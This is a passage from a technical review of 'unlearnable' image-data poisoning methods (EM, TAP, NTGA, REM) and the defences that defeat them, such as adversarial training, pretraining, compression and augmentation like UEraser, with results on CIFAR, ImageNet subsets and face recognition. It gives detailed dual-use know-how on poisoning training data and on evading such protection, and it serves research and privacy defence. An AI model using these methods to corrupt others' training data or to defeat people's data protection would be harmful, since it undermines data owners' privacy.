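None of these radii is more than half the noise budget, so the theorem doesn't apply to any row of this table, and REM's result doesn't contradict it. Fu and colleagues didn't test REM at a radius equal to the budget.

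The attacks fail in a different order on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 brings EM victims to 71.5 per cent accuracy, almost level with the clean baseline of 71.9, while NTGA victims reach 65.7. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 74.9 per cent for EM, 75.1 for TAP and 63.3 for NTGA, against a baseline of 76.2. REM remains effective on both datasets. At 4/255, its victims reach 27 per cent on CIFAR-100, against a baseline of 64.5, and 42 per cent on the ImageNet subset, against 66.6.

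Part of REM's advantage on these datasets comes from its random transformations rather than its adversary. When Fu and colleagues set the design radius to zero, which leaves EM with random transformations, victims at a training radius of 1/255 reached only 9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 13 per cent on the ImageNet subset. With plain EM, they stayed above 70 per cent on both. The transformations gave no such benefit on CIFAR-10, so results from that dataset alone understate their potential effect. By a training radius of 3/255, however, this noise had lost nearly all its effect on all three datasets.

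### Why such a small radius is enough

The theorem can't explain why TAP fails against adversarial training with a radius one-eighth of TAP's noise budget. The statistical model comes a little closer. In that model, a radius of $\eta$, half the noise budget, is enough to stop the classifier from using the shifted features, but real networks recover at smaller radii.

An experiment by Fowl and colleagues suggests a reason. When they computed TAP noise on an adversarially trained surrogate, a ResNet-18 given standard training on the poisoned data still reached 81.8 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 6.25 per cent for noise from an ordinary surrogate. TAP evidently works through brittle features that standard training picks up and adversarial training ignores, so a victim model trained adversarially, even at a small radius, learns to ignore many of them. REM and SEM, by contrast, work only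 because they use adversarially trained surrogates.

Adversarial training also worked well in other tests outside the theorem's range. Tao and colleagues repeated their experiments with the noise's Euclidean length limited to 0.5 and varied the radius of the victim's adversarial training. Their sample-wise noises did the least harm at a radius of about 0.25, class-wise noises computed on a surrogate at about 0.4, and class-wise random noise at about 0.1. Raising the radius above these values slightly reduced accuracy, and a much smaller radius left the noise effective.

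Fu and colleagues also tried adversarial training with a Euclidean limit. The protective noise could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 3.5. With a training radius of only 100/255, or about 0.39, models trained on EM data reached 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 87 for NTGA, 89 for TAP, 63 for REM and 90 for clean data. When the training instead limited the sum of the absolute changes, EM protected better than REM at the smaller of two radii, with victim accuracy of 18 per cent for EM and 29 for REM.

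### Larger budgets and partly protected datasets

Protection depends on more than the ratio of the training radius to the noise budget. Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with twice the noise. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, relative to adversarial training on clean data. In both columns, the training radius and REM's design radius are half the noise budget.

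| Noise | Budget 8/255, training radius 4/255 | Budget 16/255, training radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.9 | 20.1 |
| TAP | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| NTGA | 0.6 | 10.3 |
| REM | 41.4 | 48.4 |

With the larger noise budget of 16/255, EM and NTGA provide some protection even though neither is designed to withstand adversarial training. When the victim trains adversarially at a radius of 4/255, NTGA reduces its accuracy to 33 per cent and EM to 42 per cent. TAP still fails. The larger noise is also easier to see, so image quality suffers.

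These results also depend on the owner altering every training image. Fu and colleagues trained on mixtures of altered and clean images, and compared each with training on the clean part alone to measure how much the victim learned from the altered images. With REM noise of 8/255 on 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 and a training radius of 2/255, training on the mixture gave 83.0 per cent accuracy and training on the clean part alone gave 83.4 per cent, so adding the REM images did not improve the victim's accuracy.

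At a radius of 4/255, the same mixture gave 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.4 for the clean part alone. Adding the noised images therefore raised the victim's accuracy by almost nine points, to about a point and a half below that from a fully clean dataset. If all the data had carried the noise, accuracy would have been 48 per cent. REM's best-known result is thus of little use for predicting how well an owner is protected when their pictures make up only part of the training set, at least if the victim uses a radius that large.

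### A repeat of the comparison in 2026

Hapuarachchi and Xiong ran a new comparison on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 and a training radius of 4/255. The table shows their results, in per cent, beside those Fu and colleagues reported in 2022 for the same radius. Hapuarachchi and Xiong give only an approximate clean baseline of about 85 per cent.

| Noise | ResNet-18, 2022 | VGG-16, 2022 | VGG-19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
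| None | 89.5 | 87.5 | about 85 |
| EM | 88.6 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| TAP | 88.0 | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| NTGA | 89.0 | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| REM | 48.2 | 65.2 | 51.1 |

Both studies find that TAP and NTGA give almost no protection and that REM gives the most of the four. Their results differ for EM, which lowered the victim's accuracy by about one point in the 2022 study and about 13 in the 2026 study. Architecture probably doesn't explain the difference, since the 2022 results for VGG-16 are close to those for ResNet-18.

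Fu and colleagues trained with random flips and crops, 40,000 weight updates and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained with no augmentation, about 15,000 updates and a learning rate of 0.001. Flips and crops move the noise around, so leaving them out probably helps the data owner. This may explain why REM also did better against VGG-19 than it had against VGG-16.

The noise also differed. Hapuarachchi and Xiong took EM and TAP noise from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* and NTGA noise from Yuan and Wu's released data, which used the convolutional kernel, whereas Fu and colleagues had used the fully connected kernel. The 72.4 per cent result shows that EM can retain some effect at 4/255, but too many things differed at once to tell which change is responsible.

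### What adversarial training costs the victim

Fowl and colleagues reply that adversarial training is a poor solution for the victim, because it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. They cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet drops from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent. If victims had to accept a loss of 28 points, the attacker would have achieved much of their aim even when the defence worked.

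But the loss depends on the radius, and a victim can choose a small one. The next table shows the highest clean accuracy that Fu and colleagues measured for each noise across all their radii, with the corresponding radius in brackets. All the noise has a budget of 8/255, and REM again has a design radius of 4/255.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard training | 94.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
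| EM | 88.6% (4/255) | 71.5% (1/255) | 74.9% (1/255) |
| TAP | 92.2% (1/255) | 70.0% (1/255) | 75.1% (1/255) |
| NTGA | 89.4% (3/255) | 66.5% (2/255) | 67.0% (2/255) |
| REM | 48.2% (4/255) | 27.1% (4/255) | 41.7% (4/255) |

Against TAP on CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy is only 2.5 points below that of standard training on clean data. In the other EM and TAP cases, the loss is about 5 to 6 points. These small losses weaken the reply considerably for both methods. The reply is stronger for NTGA on the ImageNet subset, where the loss is almost 14 points. For REM, the table stops at too small a radius, and a larger one would help the victim further. Zhu and colleagues measured 82 per cent at 6/255, about 12 points below standard training on clean data.

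The victim needs some clean images to compare radii and choose the best one. Without them, the victim could use 4/255, which on CIFAR-10 gives accuracy at most 4 points below that of the best radius for EM, TAP and NTGA. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, the gap is between 4 and 12 points.

Adversarial training requires extra computation at any radius. Each update needs eleven gradients instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. This matters more when training on millions of photographs than on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training may widen the gap in accuracy between groups.

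### What the noise costs the owner

The computing time the owner needs also varies widely. Fu and colleagues report these times in hours, using one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and four for the 100-class ImageNet subset.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| TAP | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| NTGA | 5.2 | 14.6 |
| REM | 22.6 | 51.2 |

REM needs about 205 hours of processor time on the ImageNet subset. Every method takes as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Fu and colleagues cut NTGA's block size from 4,000 images to 100, which lowered its processor time and may also have weakened the noise.

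Published times for TAP range from half an hour to eleven hours (see the section on TAP), which may be partly because some include PGD restarts and others don't. Fowl and colleagues report that their typical run on CIFAR-10 takes about six hours on four processors, but would take about an eighth of that with a pretrained surrogate and a single PGD start.

Tao and colleagues needed just over five days to generate DeepConfuse noise for CIFAR-10. Class-wise random noise took about six seconds and did more harm to a ResNet-18 under standard training. Long computation is therefore hard to justify if the victim uses standard training without stopping early. REM's extra hours of computation add protection only against adversarial training, and only up to a certain perturbation radius.

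### Later noises aimed at adversarial training

SEM and the method of Fang and colleagues improve on REM at an adversarial training radius of 4/255, but that is only half the noise budget. Wen and colleagues addressed the harder case where the radius equals the budget. Their noise entangles the features of different classes, either by pushing each image's features away from the centre of its own class or by pulling them towards another class. With both the radius and the budget at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained model by 13.31 percentage points.

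This is possible because the theorem doesn't guarantee a low adversarial loss. If the classes overlap in features that survive small perturbations, the victim can't fit the altered images robustly, and the bound on the clean loss is then too high to be useful. Still, 13 points is modest compared with the effects of the four main methods under standard training.

An owner can also use noise that doesn't meet the theorem's condition. One-Pixel Shortcut, a method from 2022, changes a single pixel in each image, using the same change throughout a class. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's comparison, a VGG-19 adversarially trained on such images reached only 12.2 per cent accuracy. The victim's perturbations can change each value by at most 4/255, but the method may change the pixel by far more, so they can't undo the change. A victim who knew about the method could look for the odd pixel instead.

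### Damage to robustness instead of accuracy

Noise may also harm an adversarially trained model in a way that clean accuracy doesn't measure. People usually choose adversarial training to make a model resist attacks on its inputs after training. Tao and colleagues (2022) study "stability attacks", which are meant to remove that resistance by altering the training data.

Suppose the owner in the statistical model instead strengthens every feature, including the strong one, by the full budget, $2\eta=0.02$. The strong feature then has a mean of 1.02 and each weak feature a mean of 0.03. The victim's perturbation during training subtracts 0.02 from each, which restores the clean values of 1 and 0.01. Adversarial training on the altered data therefore produces the same classifier as standard training on clean data.

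That classifier is 95.8 per cent accurate on clean examples, so the noise has failed by the usual measure. But its accuracy drops to about 28 per cent when an attacker may change each feature of a test example by 0.02, whereas a classifier that uses only the strong feature would still get about 84 per cent right. Despite adversarial training, the victim's model is no more robust than an ordinary one.

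The victim can prevent this with a larger radius. In the statistical model, the radius must be at least $\varepsilon+\eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise budget. For any data, a radius of $2\varepsilon$ is enough to ensure robustness to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, because any point within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image is at most $2\varepsilon$ from the altered one. Tao and colleagues recommend about $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$ in practice, or 12/255 to 14/255 for a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows, and in Fu and colleagues' results it is already down to 85 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

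In the same model, noise towards the wrong class does not harm a victim whose adversarial training radius equals the noise budget. Real networks seem to behave differently. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong's reading of the 2022 experiments, NTGA slightly lowered accuracy under attack, while DeepConfuse and error-maximising noise lowered it more. Noise designed to reduce this accuracy lowered it the most. Tao and colleagues generated that noise towards the correct class, using a surrogate trained adversarially at a quarter of the usual radius, which worked better than the ordinary surrogates of earlier attacks.

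## What each method assumes about the victim, and how the assumptions hold up

A data owner can't control whether the victim uses adversarial training, has clean pictures of the same subjects, starts from a network already trained on other images, uses the pictures for a different task, or compresses them before training. Researchers state some of their assumptions about these factors and leave others implicit in how they test the noise.

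### Stated and implicit assumptions

The table's second column shows how much each method assumes the owner knows about the victim. The last column shows the additional assumptions in the method's main tests.

| Method | What the owner knows about the victim | What the owner needs | What the main tests add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Nothing about architecture, starting weights or training procedure | Labelled images and an untrained surrogate | The victim trains from scratch, with the owner's labels, on altered images only |
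| TAP | Only that the victim trains from scratch and, in the main tests, on altered images only | Labelled images and a surrogate already trained on clean images of suitable classes | The victim uses the owner's labels |
| NTGA | Not the trained weights, and the architecture only in some tests | Labelled images, clean validation images, a kernel for one network design and a guess at the training time | The victim trains from scratch, with the owner's labels, on altered images only |
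| REM | Nothing about architecture or weights, but a likely training radius and the usual flips and crops | Labelled images and a surrogate in adversarial training | The victim trains from scratch, with the owner's labels, on altered images only |

EM is described as assuming "nothing" partly because Huang and colleagues don't mention the victim's architecture, though they test several. The assumptions they list are about the owner's access to data. Fowl and colleagues explicitly state that the victim trains a new model from scratch. Yuan and Wu note in their supplement that NTGA's formula also assumes gradient descent on squared error, but the noise still works on victims trained with a different loss.

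All four methods use labels to compute the noise, so the owner has to guess how the victim will label the images. Huang and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by computing sample-wise noise for CIFAR-10's ship class, then adding the altered ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The victim model recognised 60 per cent of clean ships early in training but failed on them by the end. The noise therefore still worked when the other classes changed, although the ships kept a class of their own. Labelling them as "vehicles" would be a harder test.

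Researchers also disagree about how much data EM needs, though they mean different things by "training set". Huang and colleagues assume that the owner does not have the full training set, by which they mean everything the victim will train on, including other people's pictures. Fowl and colleagues object that EM needs the entire training set at once, by which they mean all the images the owner wants to alter. A social media company that receives pictures day by day doesn't have all of those at once.

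The objection is fair for sample-wise EM as Huang and colleagues run it, because the surrogate and all the noise patterns are optimised together. It doesn't apply to class-wise EM, where they computed the patterns from 20 per cent of the training images and added them to the rest. In Fu and colleagues' version of EM, and in REM, the owner finishes training the surrogate before computing noise for each image, and could presumably keep the surrogate to compute noise for later images.

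### What "black-box" means

Yuan and Wu call some earlier attacks white-box because the attacker must know the victim model's architecture and its exact weights after training. An owner who publishes pictures can't know either. Yuan and Wu present NTGA as the first clean-label, black-box generalisation attack on deep networks, meaning that its design doesn't depend on this knowledge. Fowl and colleagues use "black-box" for a test in which the owner doesn't know the victim's architecture, starting weights or optimiser.

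Hapuarachchi and Xiong go further than Yuan and Wu and call NTGA the only existing black-box attack of its kind, because they say the other methods compute their noise on a predetermined model. But NTGA does too, since the owner fixes the kernel's architecture, loss and spread of starting weights in advance.

None of the four methods needs the victim's weights. TAP depends most heavily on one particular set of surrogate weights, yet its noise works on a wide range of architectures. Huang and colleagues had also tested EM on architectures other than the surrogate's before NTGA appeared. The term "black-box" is therefore clearer when it describes the test, as Fowl and colleagues use it, and the surrogate is described separately. All four methods have passed black-box tests in this sense, with some exceptions covered in earlier sections, such as REM against DenseNet-121. But those tests vary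 little besides the network and its optimiser.

### Partly altered data

Clean images can keep the victim's accuracy high even if the altered ones contribute nothing, so the useful comparison is between training on the whole mixture and training on the clean images alone.

The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The EM and TAP results for training from scratch come from Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues, and the results for adversarial training come from Fu and colleagues. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested victims pretrained on ImageNet.

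| Noise | Victim's training | Share altered | Clean part alone | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, sample-wise | From scratch | 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 |
| EM, class-wise | From scratch | 80% | 84.30 | 87.23 |
| TAP | From scratch | 80% | 87.90 | 88.23 |
| TAP | From scratch | 90% | 82.30 | 85.34 |
| REM | Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 80% | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| REM | Adversarial, radius 4/255 | 80% | 79.4 | 88.1 |
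| EM | Pretrained on ImageNet | 80% | 73.88 | 80.52 |
| REM | Pretrained on ImageNet | 80% | 73.88 | 81.09 |

Sample-wise EM images add about 2.5 points to the accuracy of a victim trained from scratch. In Huang and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 84.30 per cent with 10,000 clean images and 89.77 per cent with 20,000. By interpolation, the 40,000 altered images were worth at most about 4,700 extra clean ones, so the noise removed most of their value.

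When only a tenth of the data is clean, adding the TAP images raises accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. They add less when 80 per cent of the data is altered. When half is altered, training on the mixture gives slightly lower accuracy than training on the clean half alone, by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet. Fowl and colleagues contrast this with EM, whose images were slightly helpful, but their own results show a similar benefit from TAP images when only a tenth of the data is clean.

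Pretrained victims learn much more from the altered images. Interpolating Li and colleagues' results in the same way suggests that 40,000 EM images are as useful as about 17,000 clean ones, and 40,000 REM images as useful as about 19,000. For EM and REM, these figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models gain little semantic information from protected images mixed with clean ones.

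None of these mixtures includes NTGA, but its prediction formula gives some idea of what to expect. In the earlier example, two altered training images produced a prediction of −0.125 for a test image whose true label is $+1$. Suppose the victim adds two clean images, one from each class, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the test image. If all four training images have a similarity of 0.2 to one another, the prediction after full training becomes

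$$\frac{0.45-0.55+0.6-0.4}{0.8}=0.125.$$

The clean pair is enough to correct the answer, although it would have given 0.25 on its own. NTGA's objective doesn't account for this effect, because it is computed as if the victim trained only on the altered images.

All these mixtures alter a random share of every class. An individual is more likely to alter all the pictures of one class, such as their own face. Huang and colleagues simulated this by adding EM noise to every training image of a bird and leaving CIFAR-10's other nine classes clean. With class-wise noise, the victim misclassified nearly all clean birds but still recognised the other classes. The attack's success therefore depends on whether the victim has clean pictures of the *same* subject.

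Owners may also fail to coordinate on a single pattern. When Huang and colleagues randomly gave each image one of two independently computed class-wise patterns, the victim's accuracy was 25 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a single pattern. It rose to 56 per cent when the victim also used Fast AutoAugment, a fixed policy of rotations and changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness.

### Face recognition

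Huang and colleagues' main practical test used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. They added EM noise to the training photographs of 50 of them. They generated the noise using a ResNet-18 and pictures of 100 people in a different collection, so the owner didn't need access to WebFace. The victim, an Inception-ResNet, recognised the protected people in 16 per cent of their clean test photographs and everyone else in 86 per cent.

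Fowl and colleagues repeated the test with TAP and lowered accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent. They describe the setting as the same, but they computed the noise on a model already trained on WebFace. This assumes that the data owner has a face recogniser trained on the victim's own collection, which few private individuals could obtain. Both this result and the earlier one are far above chance, which is about 0.01 per cent with so many people.

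In these tests, the model names the person in a photograph. A face verification system instead decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the features that a network extracts from each. When only the 50 people had protected pictures, Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well on them, though somewhat less well than on other people. The network had learned to tell faces apart by training on pictures of the other 10,525 people, and it can apply this skill to faces it never trained on. According to Huang and colleagues, about 2,600 people are enough to train a good feature extractor.

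Protecting the whole collection did stop verification. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect verification and 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. A few people can keep a classifier from learning their names, but they can't stop a matching system from comparing their faces, because they can't protect the whole collection.

### Pretrained victims

Verification works on protected faces because the network learned its features from other data. Pretraining also lets an ordinary classifier learn features from other data. When labelled data is scarce, it is common to start from a network trained on a large public dataset and train it further on the scraped pictures. The next table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Li and colleagues used victims pretrained on ImageNet, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong don't name the pretraining data.

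| Noise | ResNet-50, pretrained, Hapuarachchi and Xiong | ResNet-50, pretrained, Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, pretrained, Li and colleagues | ResNet-18, from scratch, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.5 | 84.1 | – |
| EM | 30.76 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 16.4 |
| TAP | 76.56 | – | – | – |
| NTGA | 55.32 | – | – | – |
| REM | 52.88 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 15.2 |

Pretraining greatly weakens both EM and REM. The two studies differ on how much protection remains, especially for REM, which leaves a ResNet-50 at 53 per cent accuracy in one and 85 per cent in the other. Hapuarachchi and Xiong again trained without flips or crops, which may explain part of the difference. They also don't report a clean baseline, so the exact accuracy loss from each noise is unknown.

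TAP is the weakest of the four in their test, although it does the most damage when Fowl and colleagues train victims from scratch. A likely reason is that a victim can learn from either the noise or the picture, and pretraining makes the picture easier to learn from. Even victims trained from scratch on TAP data learn a good deal from the pictures before they come to rely on the noise (see the section on TAP), whereas victims trained on EM data rely on the noise sooner. If so, NTGA's rank would depend on the training time the owner designed it for.

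Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. As they replaced more layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with untrained ones, accuracy on altered data fell steadily. Accuracy also depended on the pretraining data. Victims pretrained on CIFAR-100, which also contains small photographs of objects and animals, reached 49 per cent on EM data and 61 per cent on REM data. Victims pretrained on house numbers reached 28 and 38 per cent, though weaker features would also lower accuracy on clean data.

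When the victim model is pretrained, protection also depends on the scraped images. On CIFAR-100, EM noise barely changed the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, which reached 55.5 per cent with the noise and 55.7 without it. On images of house numbers, which look less like ImageNet photographs, EM noise still lowered accuracy from 91 to 38 per cent.

An owner who expects a pretrained victim can compute the noise on a pretrained surrogate. This lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74 to 56 per cent for REM, but only from 62 to 60 for EM. Li and colleagues' new method, BAIT, brings the ResNet-18 down to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. It alternates between training a pretrained surrogate on altered images with their true labels and adjusting each class's pattern so that adding it to an image from *another* class makes the surrogate predict the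 pattern's class. The pattern therefore has to override the features the network has already learned to recognise in the image.

With pretraining, Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 84 per cent on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points below the usual result from scratch. A victim who had that many labelled images and suspected nothing might well train from scratch. Someone with a few hundred images would normally use a pretrained network anyway, and would avoid much of the damage without knowing the images carried noise.

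### Other tasks and training without labels

A scraped photograph may also be used to train a model that doesn't classify pictures. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, tested EM on Taskonomy, a dataset with several kinds of label for each image. The noise did little harm to a victim model that learned four tasks together: classifying the scene, finding key points, estimating distances and dividing the picture into regions.

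Ye and colleagues suggest that the tasks conflict, so noise that makes one easy to fit may not help with the others. This is plausible, because EM works by giving the victim an easier way to lower the loss, and a single faint pattern would have to do that for four different losses. The result doesn't show that EM would fail on a single task if the owner had designed the noise for it. The test also didn't include TAP, NTGA or REM, so it gives no direct evidence about them.

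Noise can disrupt region labelling if the data owner designs it for that task. Li and colleagues compared several methods on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with object outlines marked, by measuring the overlap between the predicted and true regions. For aeroplanes, the overlap fell from 80.9 to 30.5 per cent with UnSeg, a method designed for this task, and to 40.0 per cent with BAIT noise designed for CIFAR-10 classification. For bicycles, however, the BAIT noise raised the overlap from 35.6 to 49.0 per cent.

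Contrastive learning methods such as SimCLR train without labels. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite work in which EM, error-maximising and NTGA noise all failed to protect data against contrastive learning. Noise that indicates the label is much less useful to a model that isn't trained to predict labels. SimCLR also randomly recolours images and turns some grey, which may remove part of the noise.

### Preprocessing and augmentation

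Greyscale conversion is one of the simplest ways to weaken the noise. The usual formula replaces the three colour values of a pixel with $0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$. If the noise raises red and blue by 8 and lowers green by 8, the grey value changes by

$$8\times(0.299-0.587+0.114)\approx-1.4.$$

Most of the noise cancels out, while the outlines and shading of the picture remain. JPEG compression instead divides the picture into small blocks and stores fine detail less precisely, so faint high-frequency patterns tend to disappear.

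According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) found that both operations weaken many availability attacks, including NTGA, and an earlier study had already used greyscale against EM. The owner can respond by making noise that survives greyscale conversion, such as a change of +8 in all three colours in the example above. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* also includes a version of EM adapted to account for greyscale.

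Li and colleagues tested JPEG compression with their pretrained ResNet-18. Accuracy on EM data rose from 62 per cent without compression to 68 at quality 90, a mild setting, and to 74 at quality 10. Clean images compressed to quality 10 also gave 74 per cent, so the protection had no remaining effect at that setting. But heavy compression also destroys real detail, which lowers accuracy on clean images by ten points. For REM, quality 40 gave the highest accuracy, 79 per cent.

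Victims often augment their images during training, usually to improve accuracy rather than to remove noise. Cutout blanks out a square of the image. CutMix replaces a patch with one from another image, and Mixup blends two whole images. Both combine the labels in proportion. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Huang and colleagues measured it for EM, and Fowl and colleagues measured it for targeted TAP.

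| Augmentation | EM, sample-wise | EM, class-wise | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 19.9 | 16.4 | 7.3 |
| Cutout | 19.3 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| CutMix | 22.4 | 16.2 | 10.1 |
| Mixup | 58.5 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.7 | 22.9 | – |

Class-wise EM noise is fairly robust to all four augmentations, as Huang and colleagues say of EM in general, but Mixup alone nearly triples the victim's accuracy under sample-wise noise. TAP is more robust, and Gaussian smoothing raises accuracy only to 12 per cent. Fowl and colleagues also tried a technique from privacy research, training with clipped and randomly perturbed gradients, which raised accuracy to 25 per cent.

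Stronger augmentation does much better. UEraser, a method from 2023, creates several randomly distorted versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but the changes can be far larger than any noise budget. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, try to learn the distortions instead of choosing them by hand:

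1. Train a ResNet-18 on the altered images until it relies on the noise, then freeze it.
2. Learn which combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, most increase the frozen network's loss.
3. Train a new model on the distorted images. For the first 50 of 200 epochs, create several versions of each image and keep the one with the highest loss.

If $T$ is the combined distortion, $f$ the frozen network and $\phi$ the features of another network trained on ImageNet, step 2 maximises

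$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x)),y\big)-0.1\,\|\phi(T(x))-\phi(x)\|^2-0.1\,\|T(x)-x\|^2.$$

The two penalties keep the image recognisable, because the easiest way to raise the loss would otherwise be to destroy it. The table compares this method with a random choice from the same operations and with UEraser, all on the same training schedule. The figures are clean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

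| Distortions | No noise | EM | TAP | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned on EM data | 95.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 |
| Random | 94.8 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| UEraser | 91.9 | 83.9 | 88.4 | 90.2 |

The older UEraser is best against all three noises, although it lowers the victim's accuracy on clean data by a few points. The learned distortions are too specific to EM to work well against NTGA. When Dang and colleagues learned them on NTGA data instead, accuracy rose from 55 to 86 per cent. The first two rows give identical results for EM and TAP to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of those columns.

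Choosing the hardest version in step 3 also seems to matter a lot, since clean accuracy stayed near 25 per cent when the model trained in the ordinary way with the learned distortions. None of the three methods needs clean images from the victim's own classes, so a victim can use them even when every image in the dataset carries noise.

The victim can also clean the images before training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe AVATAR (2023), which adds random noise to each altered image to drown out the faint pattern. A pretrained diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones, then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. AVATAR defeated EM, TAP and NTGA, and did better than Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, but the victim needs a diffusion model trained on clean images of the same kind. A later method based on autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild an image,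 reportedly works better.

Orthogonal projection, which an earlier section describes, is another option against class-wise EM and NTGA.

### Victims who train later

Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that the victim has a lasting advantage because the owner can't revise the noise after release. The victim can store the scraped copies and wait for a better training method.

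The argument doesn't require every new method to be an improvement. Let $D$ be the stored images and $M_t$ the set of training methods available at time $t$. The best accuracy the victim could reach is

$$A(t)=\max_{m\in M_t}\ \text{accuracy}(m,D).$$

As long as old methods remain available, $M_t$ can only grow, so $A(t)$ can never fall. For example, the learned distortions of 2026 do worse than UEraser, but a victim can still use UEraser. An owner who relied on EM in early 2021 would have had to anticipate UEraser and diffusion-based cleaning, both from 2023, and the growing use of pretrained networks.

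In practice the advantage is smaller than the formula implies. The victim needs some clean test images to find out which method works best, and the stored pictures may become less useful over time. A company that wants to recognise people today gains little from a method that arrives in five years, so some owners may need only a delay. But faces change slowly, so old photographs can identify a person for many years.

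An owner can switch to stronger noise only for new pictures. Earlier pictures stay in circulation with the old noise, and once a victim can recover the clean versions, these become the clean part of a mixed dataset. On CIFAR-10, a clean fifth of the images was enough to train a model from scratch to 84 to 88 per cent accuracy.
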